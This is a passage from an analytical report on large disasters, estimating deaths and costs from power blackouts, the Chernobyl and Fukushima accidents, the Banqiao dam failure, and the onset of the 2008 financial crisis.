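Severe cold also kills people whose power stays on, so neither figure isolates the effect of the blackout. A comparison among nursing homes that went through the same storm comes closer. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares the 231 Texas homes that lost power or water with more than 900 that reported no such loss. It associates the loss with a mortality rate 0.13 percentage points higher (95 percent interval: 0.03 to 0.23).

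FERC and NERC also cite an estimate by analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion. More than 14 million people had to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria wrecked much of Puerto Rico's transmission and distribution network, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. The government first counted 64 deaths. According to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, this was a gross underestimate because the island had not adopted the US procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly.

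The government then commissioned a study from George Washington University. The researchers used death records from earlier years to estimate the excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018. They also accounted for the many people who had left, which raised the estimate because fewer deaths would be expected in a smaller population. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a 95 percent interval of 2,658 to 3,290, and the government adopted 2,975 as the official toll.

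*Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* compares this with an estimate of 4,645 from a survey led by Harvard researchers. Their interviewers asked 3,299 randomly chosen households whether anyone had died between the hurricane and the end of 2017. The households reported 38 deaths, and the researchers applied the resulting death rate to the whole island. A survey can find deaths that nobody linked to the hurricane, but this estimate is based on only 38 deaths, so its 95 percent interval is wide, from 793 to 8,498. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and the one based on death records is much more precise. A later review of all the estimates put the death toll at 3,000 to 3,500.

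Between the hurricane and the end of the year, the average household in the survey went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. Households attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

A large part of the death toll in Puerto Rico probably came after the storm had passed, when the main danger was the lack of power, water and medical care. BuzzFeed News also applied its method there and found 961 excess deaths in roughly the first six weeks, about a third of the total that the George Washington researchers found over six months. The two methods differ, and BuzzFeed News did not allow for people leaving, so the true share for the early weeks may be higher.

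### Cuba since 2024

Cuba has about ten million people and no link to another country's grid. In October 2024 the failure of its largest power station blacked out the whole island, and the grid collapsed again more than once as operators tried to restart it. More national blackouts followed in 2025. They became more frequent in 2026, after Venezuelan oil deliveries stopped and the United States tightened restrictions on fuel shipments to the island.

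Straight Arrow News' *Cuba sees third power grid collapse in a month* describes a typical case from March 2026. One generating unit failed at the Nuevitas power station, and the other generators then dropped out in a cascade. By the next morning only 72,000 of Havana's roughly two million residents had electricity, supplied by small local networks. The whole grid failed again on 6 July (Robles, 2026, *Cuba suffers nationwide blackout after power grid collapses*) and on 18 September.

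News organisations disagree about how many such collapses there have been. CBS News called the September blackout at least the sixth of the year in *Cuba's power grid collapses again* (2026), while Morales counted it as the eighth in *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026* (2026). Fakti's *Cubas national power grid collapses* (2026) suggests that only some counts include partial failures. On 25 October another line fault cut off two eastern provinces, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026).

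Cuba's power shortage between grid collapses matters more than the number of collapses. Fakti reports that before the September collapse, Cuba had about 1,110 MW available at peak hours to meet a demand of 3,200 MW, and some areas went without power for more than 30 hours at a time while the national grid was running. If about two-thirds of demand went unmet all day, rationing would cause as many person-hours without power in three or four days as the whole Iberian blackout did. It probably takes somewhat longer, because the shortage is smaller outside peak hours.

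Long blackouts can happen without equipment being destroyed, as they have in Cuba. The country's old power stations often break down, and it doesn't have enough fuel or spare parts to keep them running. After each restart the grid has almost no spare capacity, so the next fault can bring it down again. The outages have disrupted water pumping, mobile phone service and the storage of food and medicine. Any deaths they cause are hard to separate from those caused by the wider economic crisis.

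### How deaths grow with time

The table below compares the blackouts that have estimates of excess deaths, using person-days without power.

| Blackout | People without power | Time without power | Person-days | Excess deaths | Deaths per million people | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Spain, 2025 | 45 million | about 10 hours | 19 million | 167 | 3.7 | 9 |
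| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | up to 2 days | up to 16 million | 90 | 11 | at least 6 |
| Texas, 2021 | 4.5 million | up to 4 days | up to 18 million | 702 | 156 | at least 39 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | 280 million | 2,975 | 900 | 11 |

The average Puerto Rican spent about 200 times as long without power as the average Spaniard, and the death rate was about 240 times as high. Texas had a high death rate for the time people spent without power, probably because of the cold. Its rate may also be too high, because FERC and NERC count 4.5 million people without power, while many news reports gave 4.5 million as the number of homes and businesses. If the news reports are right, more than ten million people lost power and the rate was around 15.

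Outside severe cold, blackouts have killed very roughly ten people per million person-days, though the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Maria also blocked roads and damaged hospitals, which may have caused some of the deaths, and the 84 days leave out everything after December 2017. García-García and colleagues estimate 84 and 83 excess deaths in the two days after the Spanish blackout but found none on the day itself, so deaths do not follow the outage hour by hour. The Spanish excess also fades when researchers look at the whole week.

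At this rate, doubling the length of a blackout does as much harm as doubling the number of people it reaches. Duration has mattered more in practice because it varies more. The Indian blackout of 31 July 2012 reached about a hundred times as many people as Hurricane Maria's blackout in Puerto Rico, but it caused only 83 million person-days without power, less than a third of Maria's total.

The death rate in Puerto Rico was not much higher than in Spain, which is surprising because stored fuel, food and water run out within days. One likely reason is that the mainland United States and other places with working grids sent generators, fuel, food and repair crews. Many of the sickest people could also leave. A blackout that also reached those places would probably have a much higher death rate.

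### What could prevent a quick recovery

The operators in India and Iberia had undamaged equipment, enough fuel, and neighbours or hydroelectric stations that could start the rest of the grid. Texas might have had much more trouble restarting its grid. It had 28 black-start units, all of which used gas as their main fuel. *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* reports that 82 percent of them had an outage or another problem during the storm. A total collapse could have left the state without power for weeks. FERC took part in a follow-up study of whether such units would be available when needed.

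If all 29 million Texans had lost power for two weeks, the storm's rate of somewhere between 15 and 39 deaths per million person-days would have meant roughly 6,000 to 16,000 deaths. The cold lasted less than two weeks, which would have lowered the toll, but water and medical supplies would have been far scarcer than they were during the storm.

Lost communications can also delay a restart. Telephone networks need electricity, so the longer the blackout lasts, the harder it becomes for crews to coordinate the restart. Radios and satellite phones help if the crews have them and know how to use them.

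Destroyed transformers could delay recovery longer than anything else. Large power transformers raise the voltage of a power station's output for long-distance transmission, or lower it again near cities. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel that advises the US president, reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers, or about one and a half to four years. The average wait for transformers of all kinds had risen from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks.

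These times include the wait for a place in the factory's queue. In 2012 the US Department of Energy gave a typical range of only 5 to 16 months, so an urgent order that went to the front of the queue could take much less than four years. Utilities also keep some spares and can often route power around a missing transformer, so losing a few would rarely black out a large area for long. Losing hundreds at once could, because there would be too few spares and factories could not build all the replacements at the same time.

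Relays normally prevent losses on that scale, so an accident would cause them only if relays failed in many places at once. Without such damage, the main dangers are failed black starts, lost communications and fuel shortages, which could prolong a blackout by days or weeks but probably not years.

### What a long blackout could cost

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, estimates that a cyberattack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. The total would be 700 million person-days without power, at about $140 per person-day, or $6 per person-hour. By this measure, the Iberian blackout was a thirtieth as large, at about 23 million person-days, and the Indian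 one was about an eighth as large.

In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a larger scenario, in which 93 million people in the northeastern United States lose power. Insurance Journal reported that the cost is $243 billion in the main version and more than $1 trillion in the most extreme one, or about $2,600 and $10,750 per person. At GovAI's $140 a day, these totals would require everyone to be without power for about 18 or 75 days, but in the scenario some places have power back within a day while others wait for weeks. Lloyd's must therefore be assuming a higher cost per day, partly because it includes damaged equipment and disrupted supply chains. If the average outage in the main version lasted a week, the cost would be about $370 per person per day.

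Losses from real blackouts vary even more. In *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, puts the losses from the 2003 North American blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion. He describes 50 million people as being without power for four days, which would make the loss $20 to $50 per person-day. Most of them had power back sooner, so the true figure is higher. The Texas estimate comes to more than $4,000 per person-day if 4.5 million people lost power, as FERC and NERC report, or well over $1,000 if the 4.5 million were homes and businesses. It was so high partly because the state's refineries and chemical plants, which supply much of the world, lost half of their February production.

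At a cost of $140 per person per day, a blackout would reach the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe after 70 billion person-days without power. That is equivalent to all 340 million Americans losing power for nearly seven months.

### Could nine in ten Americans die?

The most extreme claim about blackouts comes from testimony to the US Congress about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that can damage electrical equipment over a very wide area. At a House committee hearing in July 2008, a congressman described a novel in which 90 percent of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. He asked William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on EMP, whether this was realistic, and Graham answered that it was in the correct range. Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked for the commission, later told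 Congress that a year-long national blackout could kill up to 90 percent of Americans.

Graham based the figure on an estimate of how many people a basically rural economy without modern infrastructure could support, not on a model of deaths. He put that number at about 30 million, a tenth of the US population at the time and close to the population in 1860. Americans today have better crops and far more farmland than in 1860, but they lack the draught animals, the hand tools and the skills to use them.

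If all 340 million Americans were without power for a year and died at the rate seen in past blackouts, ten per million person-days, about 1.2 million would die. For nine in ten to die, the rate would have to be about 250 times higher. That is possible, since people die within days without water and within weeks or months without food, but hardly anyone died of thirst or hunger in the blackouts used to calculate the lower rate.

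*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), by Moersdorf, the engineer David Denkenberger and colleagues, examines an even larger loss, in which electricity fails worldwide and no region can help another. It uses a statistical model to estimate how this would affect maize, rice, soybean and wheat harvests. In the first year, while farmers could still ration their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 percent lower than before the blackout, and in parts of Europe and the Americas the loss could reach 75 percent.

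Such a loss could cause famine in much of the world, but it does not by itself imply that nine in ten Americans would starve. The United States feeds much of its maize to animals or turns it into fuel, and people could eat some of that maize. Ninety percent would die only if food transport and water supply failed almost completely and people found hardly any substitutes for a year. Denkenberger and colleagues have argued in other work that nearly everyone could survive a global loss of industry if societies prepared for it, for instance by planning a return to animal power for farming and transport.

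Other studies find that the damage itself would be smaller. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund, concluded that an EMP could black out several states but would probably not destroy large numbers of transformers. In 2012 NERC concluded that a severe solar storm, which drives currents through long power lines, was more likely to cause a voltage collapse than widespread transformer damage. Knake mentions scenarios in which a cyberattack leads to hunger and social collapse, but he expects outages to last days in most places and up to several weeks in others.

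The two sides disagree mainly about how much equipment would be destroyed, and whether any region would have enough power to help the others. If transformers fail across a whole country and nobody can replace them for a year, stocks of food, fuel and medicine run out everywhere at once. If most transformers survive, operators can restart part of the grid within days or weeks and use it to supply the rest, and the death toll would probably be closer to estimates based on past blackouts.

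## Chernobyl and the Banqiao dam

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. It was the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. The deadliest dam failure on record happened in August 1975, when the remains of a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam and 61 others in the Chinese province of Henan. Unlike a blackout, a reactor or dam accident harms people by releasing radioactive material or water, so the worst possible accident depends largely on how much the site holds and how many people live within reach.

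### The explosion at Chernobyl

That night the operators were running reactor 4 at low power for a safety test. They had withdrawn most of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. In this type of reactor, the reaction speeds up when cooling water turns to steam, and the extra heat makes more steam. The control rods had graphite tips, which briefly raised the power in the lower part of the core as the rods went back in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power rose within seconds to many times its normal maximum. Explosions threw off the reactor's lid and tore open the building, which had no containment structure strong enough to withstand them. Graphite from the core burned for about ten days, and the heat carried radioactive material high into the air.

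About half of the core's iodine-131 and about a third of its caesium-137 escaped. Both evaporate easily, whereas most of the uranium and plutonium stayed in or near the building. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than a thousandth is left after three months. It does its damage early, mostly in the thyroid gland, which collects iodine. Caesium-137 is the main reason people cannot go home, because it takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity and a tenth is still there after a century. *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*, by the Princeton researchers von Hippel and Schoeppner, puts Chernobyl's release of caesium-137 at 85 petabecquerels (PBq). One petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.

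The accident could have spread to the rest of the plant, which had three other working reactors. Firefighters put out the fires on the roof next to reactor 3 within hours, and many of them died of the radiation. The authorities evacuated the roughly 50,000 people of Pripyat, the nearest city, within 40 hours. According to the Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl’s Legacy*, a review by eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, the authorities moved 116,000 people in the spring and summer of 1986 and another 220,000 in later years. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives the number of people ordered to leave as 164,700, which is higher than the Forum's figure for 1986.

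Iodine tablets cut the average thyroid dose in Pripyat by a factor of six. Elsewhere, many children kept drinking milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. By 2002, doctors in the three countries had diagnosed more than 4,000 thyroid cancers in people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. Most of these patients responded well to treatment, and the Forum knew of 15 who had died.

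The accident's cost is harder to establish than the amount of radioactive material it released. Belarus has estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion, but the Soviet economy collapsed five years after the accident, and nobody can cleanly separate the losses caused by each. Some of the harm came from fear. Von Hippel and Schoeppner cite a survey of Ukrainians 20 years later, in which an extra dose equal to about one year of natural radiation was associated with lower satisfaction with life and more diagnosed mental disorders. The survey's estimate of this loss of well-being was $5 billion to $15 billion a year, or 2 to 6 percent of Ukraine's national output.

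### Why estimates of Chernobyl's deaths differ

Nearly everyone agrees on the early deaths. The Forum counts 28 emergency workers who died of acute radiation sickness in 1986, two people who died of injuries and one who probably died of a heart attack. In *Chernobyl at 40 years*, Gale (2026), a doctor who treated the victims, counts 29 deaths among more than 200 people with high doses, and three from the explosion. Nobody outside the plant and the emergency crews received enough radiation to fall ill at once. By mid-2005, experts had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation from the accident, according to *Chernobyl* (2005), a World Health Organization news release.

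The larger figures are projections of cancer deaths over the following decades. Scientists estimate the radiation dose that a population received, in sieverts or thousandths of a sievert (mSv), and multiply it by a risk derived mainly from studies of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan:

deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per sievert

The formula relies on the linear no-threshold model, under which cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. The model predicts as many cancer deaths among a thousand people who receive 1 mSv each as among ten people who receive 100 mSv each, because the total dose is one person-sievert in both cases.

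*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018), a briefing on a 2006 study, compares three projections. The table below gives the total dose for each projection, calculated by multiplying its population by its average dose.

| Population | People | Average dose | Predicted cancer deaths | Total dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths per 1,000 person-sieverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
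| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | 600,000 | 66 mSv | 4,000 | 40,000 | 100 |
| The same people and residents of less contaminated areas nearby | 6 million | 14 mSv | 9,000 | 84,000 | 107 |
| 40 European countries, with only the worst-affected part of Russia | 570 million | 0.5 mSv | 16,000 | 285,000 | 56 |

The Chernobyl Forum popularized an estimate of 4,000 deaths in 2005. After criticism that this left out millions of people with lower doses, the WHO issued a statement giving a figure of up to 9,000, openDemocracy reported. Both estimates come from the same 1996 study and differ only in whom they cover. Cardis and colleagues then extended the calculation to most of Europe. They covered 950 times as many people as the Forum but estimated only four times as many deaths, because the average dose was much smaller. They also used newer risk models, which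 give about half as many deaths per unit of dose, probably because these models treat a dose spread over years as less harmful than the same dose received at once. At the older rate, the European total would be about 30,000, still within their 95 percent interval of 6,700 to 38,000.

The no-threshold assumption matters most for the European figure. The average European received 0.5 mSv from Chernobyl over 20 years, as much as natural sources deliver in six months. If doses that small cause no cancer, the prediction should exclude all the deaths outside Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, which are somewhat under half of the total, and many of those inside these countries. Cardis and colleagues acknowledge the controversy but follow a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which reviewed the evidence and concluded that even the smallest dose could slightly raise the risk.

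Counting actual cancers is unlikely to settle the question. Europeans will develop several hundred million cancers from other causes by 2065, and Cardis and colleagues doubt that national statistics could ever reveal the extra ones. Studies of heavily exposed groups are somewhat more informative. *Cancers after Chornobyl* describes a group of 360,700 people from contaminated parts of the Zhytomyr and Kyiv regions. Between 1990 and 2016, the researchers found 450 thyroid cancers where they expected about 348, but no excess of solid cancers overall. At the rates in the table, this group's dose would cause roughly 450 to 850 cancer deaths over their lifetimes. Doctors had registered nearly 27,000 cancers in the group by 2016, so changes in diagnosis and record-keeping could easily hide an increase of that size.

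Estimates above 16,000 deaths usually come from counting more people or assuming a higher risk. The UN's scientific committee on radiation once put the worldwide dose at 600,000 person-sieverts, which would mean about 34,000 deaths at the rate per unit of dose that Cardis and colleagues assume for Europe. Greenpeace has published an estimate of up to 90,000, and a book by Chris Busby and Alexey Yablokov claims millions. Even one million deaths would require about 30 times that rate. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund 2011) suggests that it may be best to give only orders of magnitude. If there is no dose below which radiation causes no cancer, the death toll is probably on the order of ten thousand.

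### The pool fire that nearly happened at Fukushima

Chernobyl's caesium release is the largest on record from a reactor accident, but the reactor kept about two-thirds of its caesium, so a complete release from the same core would have been three times as large. An accident can also involve several reactors at once. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. Their containment structures and the buildings around them held back about 98 percent of the caesium, and without them the release could have been 50 times as large. Between 6 and 20 PBq of caesium-137 escaped, less than a quarter of Chernobyl's release.

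A plant's largest store of caesium may be outside its reactors, in the pools of water where operators keep used fuel. This fuel still gives off heat, so if the water drains or boils away, the metal tubes around the fuel heat up. At about 1,200 °C, the tubes react violently with steam, producing more heat, which sets the fuel alight, and hydrogen, which can explode and blow off the roof. Fukushima's pool 4 contained about 900 PBq of caesium-137, ten times what Chernobyl released. A hydrogen explosion on 15 March destroyed the walls and roof above the pool.

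Von Hippel and Schoeppner reconstruct what happened next from the records of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and a simulation by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The pool was losing about 80 tonnes of water a day. Without more water, the top half of the fuel would have been exposed by about 25 March and would have caught fire. Crews began pumping water in on 22 March with a long-armed concrete pump, but they had no way to measure the level and wrongly concluded that the pool was full. The water they added would have delayed a fire only until about 9 April. The fuel stayed covered because about 600 tonnes of water leaked in past a gate from the space above the neighbouring reactor, which workers had flooded for maintenance before the earthquake.

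During those weeks Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, how bad things could get. In his 20-page answer of 25 March, which The Japan Times (2012) obtained, Kondo wrote that a fire in pool 4 could force people to leave areas up to 170 kilometres away, and that the government might have to help those who wanted to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away, including central Tokyo. He assumed that the fire would release one or two reactor cores' worth of caesium, out of the 2.4 cores' worth in the pool. According to a paper from the Austrian ministry BMK, 50 million people would have had to move. Kondo later told The Japan Times that the scenario was "total fiction". He had assumed that the wind would blow towards Tokyo, and had drawn up the scenario to work out how to prevent anything like it.

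Von Hippel and Schoeppner tested how much the wind mattered by simulating the release of nearly all of the pool's caesium in the actual weather of spring 2011. They counted the people living where contamination would have exceeded roughly the level at which Japan ordered evacuations.

| Start of the fire | Share of caesium falling on Japan | Area to evacuate | People to relocate |
|---|---|---|---|
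| 9 April, wind mostly out to sea | 5 percent | 4,300 km² | 1.6 million |
| 19 March, wind towards Tokyo | 23 percent | 31,000 km² | 35 million |

The same fire would have displaced 22 times as many people if the wind had blown in the other direction. The pool could have burned as early as 19 March only if the earthquake had made it leak, which it had not, so von Hippel and Schoeppner describe the higher figure as close to the maximum credible case. The lower figure, 1.6 million, is still nearly five times the number of people who had to leave their homes after Chernobyl.

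### A fuel fire in the United States

American pools hold more used fuel. US utilities expected to send it away for reprocessing, but abandoned the plan in 1981. They have no permanent place to put it, so they pack it tightly into pools designed for a fraction of the amount. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate that a fire in an average pool would release about 1,600 PBq of caesium-137, 19 times as much as Chernobyl, and force 3.5 million people to move.

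Von Hippel and Schoeppner repeated the calculation for Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, using the weather on the first day of each month of 2015. They found that an average of roughly 15 million people would have to relocate, more than four times the NRC's figure. Their result is higher partly because the NRC's figure is an average over all plants, and more people live around Peach Bottom than around most. Von Hippel and Schoeppner also followed US Environmental Protection Agency advice, which bases relocation on the dose a person would receive outdoors. NRC staff apparently allowed for the shielding that buildings provide, so people would have to leave a much smaller area.

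In a sensitivity test, the NRC staff put the average damage at about $700 billion, of which $266 billion was lost property and the rest was a value they assigned to the radiation doses. At the rate that Cardis and colleagues use for Europe, those doses would cause around 60,000 cancer deaths. *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool* (von Hippel and Schoeppner, 2017) raises the figure to about $2 trillion because it includes losses more than 50 miles from the plant and applies a stricter limit on contaminated land, like the one used after Chernobyl. That total would be a fifth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe.

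Japan's experience suggests that even a careful estimate can leave out large costs. The NRC staff assumed that nearly everyone could return within a year and that only the damaged plant would close. Japan shut almost all of its reactors for at least five years, and its utilities spent about $144 billion on fossil fuel to replace the lost output. By mid-2015 the government had approved compensation of $57 billion, or $650,000 for each person forced to move, compared with $76,000 per person in the NRC's estimate of property losses.

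Utilities could greatly reduce the possible release by moving fuel into air-cooled steel and concrete casks after five years in the pool. The NRC staff found that the remaining fuel would produce too little hydrogen for an explosion, and that a fire would release at most 11 PBq from a pool that might otherwise release 900. But they estimated the chance of a fire at about one in 10,000 for each pool over its reactor's remaining licensed life, or about 1 percent for the whole country, and judged this too low to justify buying the casks. Multiplying $700 billion by one in 10,000 gives an expected benefit of $70 million per pool, against a cost of $50 million. The official analysis put the benefit at $6.6 million because it excluded harm beyond 50 miles, used an outdated value for radiation doses and discounted future benefits by 7 percent a year. In 2014 the commissioners voted four to one to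 close the matter.

The proposal has had critics since 2003, when an earlier version stressed the risk of terrorism. In a fact sheet, the NRC staff concluded that this version failed to justify costly new measures. *Spent Fuel Pools Protect The Public. Don’t Believe Skeptics*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, objects to a later article that von Hippel and Schoeppner wrote with Edwin Lyman. No pool fire has happened, and the estimates of damage assume that one does. But the NRC's estimate of the probability also has weak points. Its staff ruled out a slow loss of water like the one in pool 4 because they did not believe that a plant could remain out of control for more than three days, yet at Fukushima it took a month to find out how much water was in the pool.

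### Banqiao, August 1975

The Chinese government built the Banqiao dam, a clay and earth embankment on the River Ru, in the early 1950s to control floods. Engineers repaired and strengthened it a few years later after cracks appeared. They designed it to withstand a flood expected once in 1,000 years, which they estimated would come from about 530 millimetres of rain over three days. The hydrologist Chen Xing wanted 12 gates to release water, but officials were eager to store water for irrigation and allowed only five. Chen criticised the dam-building policy and lost his post.

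Early in August 1975, Typhoon Nina came ashore, weakened and then stalled over Henan. More than a metre of rain fell in a single day at the worst-hit point, more than the area normally gets in a year. The three-day total there was about three times what the Banqiao dam's designers had allowed for. Silt partly blocked the gates. The dam's managers could not release water freely at first because the river below was already in flood, and by the time the danger became clear, the storm had cut the telephone and telegraph lines. Shortly after midnight on 8 August, water poured over the top and washed the embankment away. Concrete dams can often survive this, but earth dams rarely do, because the water carries off the material that holds them up.

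About 700 million cubic metres of water escaped in around six hours. It spread across the plain in a wave several metres high and about ten kilometres wide, moving as fast as a car. Most people were asleep and had no warning. In all, 62 dams failed that night, including the Shimantan dam on a nearby river and dozens of smaller ones. The water covered some 12,000 square kilometres where about ten million people lived, and destroyed more than five million houses.

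### How many people died at Banqiao?

The Chinese government kept the toll secret for decades. The official count is that about 26,000 people drowned, though another widely quoted count is around 85,000. Many survivors were cut off for more than a week with little food or clean water and depended on airdropped supplies. One estimate is that hunger and disease killed another 145,000, for a total of 171,000. Other estimates of the total range from 126,000 to about 240,000. The storm would have flooded much of the plain even if every dam had held, so the dam failures did not cause all of these deaths.

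If the estimate of 145,000 later deaths is roughly right, more than five times as many people died in the weeks after the flood as in the flood itself. The volume of water limited how many people could drown, but the number who died later depended on how quickly help arrived. In Puerto Rico, more people also died in the aftermath of Hurricane Maria than in the storm itself, though on a smaller scale.

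Banqiao's reservoir could hold 492 million cubic metres, 22 times as much as the larger of the dams at Derna. Yet its flood drowned only about twice as many people, going by the official figure for Banqiao and CRED's count for Derna. In Henan the water spread over a plain of villages and small towns instead of pouring straight into a city, as it did at Derna.

The official count of people who drowned at Banqiao is higher than the 16,000 deaths that Cardis and colleagues predict for Chernobyl, though within their range of uncertainty. With deaths from hunger and disease included, Banqiao's toll is about ten times their prediction and nearly twice Greenpeace's estimate for Chernobyl. Banqiao's victims also lost more years of life on average, because many were children, whereas most radiation-induced cancers kill decades after exposure.

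A future dam failure could release far more water. The Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze can hold about 39 billion cubic metres, 80 times as much as Banqiao, and tens of millions of people live downstream. Because it is a massive concrete dam, it is much less likely to collapse from overtopping. People in the more distant cities would have many hours to leave if the warning reached them.

### Does concentration determine the size of a disaster?

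The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *The Next Catastrophe*, argues that societies put too much effort into preventing disasters and too little into making them smaller. He traces the danger to concentrations of energy and toxic material, of people in risky places, and of economic and political power. A single rail car can carry 90 tons of chlorine through a city, and he writes that a release could endanger up to seven million people. He recommends storing less in one place and housing fewer people near it. He expects organisations to fail sooner or later, so he considers a small store of toxic material safer than a large, well-guarded one.

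The leak at Bhopal in India fits this argument closely. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide factory and reacted with methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. About 40 tonnes escaped as gas and drifted through crowded neighbourhoods nearby. Several safety systems, including the tank's refrigeration, were out of service. Around half a million people breathed the gas, and estimates of the death toll range from about 2,300 in the first official count to 15,000 or more. The factory used the chemical only as an ingredient, so it could have made small amounts as it needed them. The same mistakes would have done far less harm if the tank had held one tonne, or if the plant had stood well away from the city.

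At Chernobyl, concentration explains the possible harm better than the actual harm. The core contained three times as much caesium as escaped, and people nearby could leave before receiving most of the dose they would have got from the contaminated ground. Fukushima's cores and pools contained far more caesium than Chernobyl's reactor but released far less. The wind can change the number of people affected twentyfold, even when the amount of caesium is the same. Perrow's concentrations therefore set something close to a physical limit on the harm, but a containment building or an evacuation can keep an accident well below it.

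Banqiao shows that splitting up a hazard, as Perrow advises, helps only if the parts do not fail for the same reason. Perrow calls dams a concentration that "we can do little about", but an obvious way to apply his advice would be to build many small reservoirs instead of a few large ones. Henan had dozens of small reservoirs, and they failed together. Suppose that each of ten reservoirs has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If they fail only together, in the same storm, the chance is 1 percent, the same as for a single large reservoir. Small reservoirs on the same river can be even worse, because the water from a broken dam can overwhelm the next one. Splitting up the hazard works better with fuel casks, since each holds a small part of the fuel, needs no pumps or water, and can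 stay intact if another one fails.

Perrow also argues that concentrated power lets the other concentrations grow, generally through deregulation. Perrow (2011) applied this to Fukushima, and *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) adds that Chernobyl and Bhopal happened because managers ignored safety rather than because the technology was too complex to control. Chen's treatment suggests that power mattered at Banqiao too. But deregulation cannot explain Banqiao or Chernobyl. In both countries the state owned the plant or dam, set the safety rules and controlled the press, so nobody independent could force it to act on a warning.

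Soon after the Fukushima accident, Perrow (2011) wrote in *Fukushima, risk, and probability* that nothing people build except nuclear bombs has as much catastrophic potential as a nuclear power plant. He expected a serious accident to kill hundreds or even thousands of people and contaminate large areas for up to a century. Banqiao is a counterexample if disasters are judged by deaths, but his case is stronger on land and money. Farmers can return to a flooded plain once the water drains, but caesium from a large pool fire could keep millions of people away from their homes for decades.

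## The 2008 financial crisis

In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and within days banks in much of the world had nearly stopped lending to one another. Haldane (2010), then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, estimated in his speech *The $100 Billion Question* that world output in 2009 was about 6.5 percent lower than it would have been without the crisis. The crisis caused no physical damage, yet it cost more than any blackout, reactor accident or dam failure on record. The amount of water in a reservoir limits the damage a dam failure can do, but no similar limit applies to a financial panic. Central banks and governments stopped this one with loans, guarantees and public spending, so the size of a future crisis depends on whether they could do so again.

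### How mortgage losses became a panic

Banks invest mostly borrowed money, so a small loss can force them into large sales. Suppose a firm buys $100 of securities with $95 of borrowed money and $5 of its own. If their price falls by 2 percent, the securities are worth $98 and only $3 of the firm's own money is left. To get its debt back down to 95 percent of what it owns, the firm has to sell $38 of securities, leaving it with $60. Those sales push the price down further, and other firms that own the same securities have to sell too, much as failures cascade through a power grid.

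American house prices began to fall in 2006 or 2007. Lenders had made many mortgages to people who were unlikely to repay them, and banks had packaged these loans into securities and sold them around the world. Few investors could tell who would bear the losses. In July 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns told clients that one of its mortgage funds had almost no value left. In August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their assets.

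Investment banks were especially vulnerable because they had few ordinary deposits. They borrowed for a day or a few days at a time, with securities as collateral, and had to keep renewing the loans. Once lenders doubted the collateral, they demanded more of it or refused to renew. A bank can fail this way within days, even if its securities would eventually have paid out in full, so every lender has a reason to stop lending before the others do.

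When Bear Stearns ran out of money in March 2008, JPMorgan Chase took it over with help from the Federal Reserve, and Bear Stearns's creditors lost nothing. On 15 September the government let Lehman Brothers fail. In *The Financial Crisis* (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2015), the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi argue that this inconsistency caused much of the damage, because creditors no longer knew which other firms the government would rescue.

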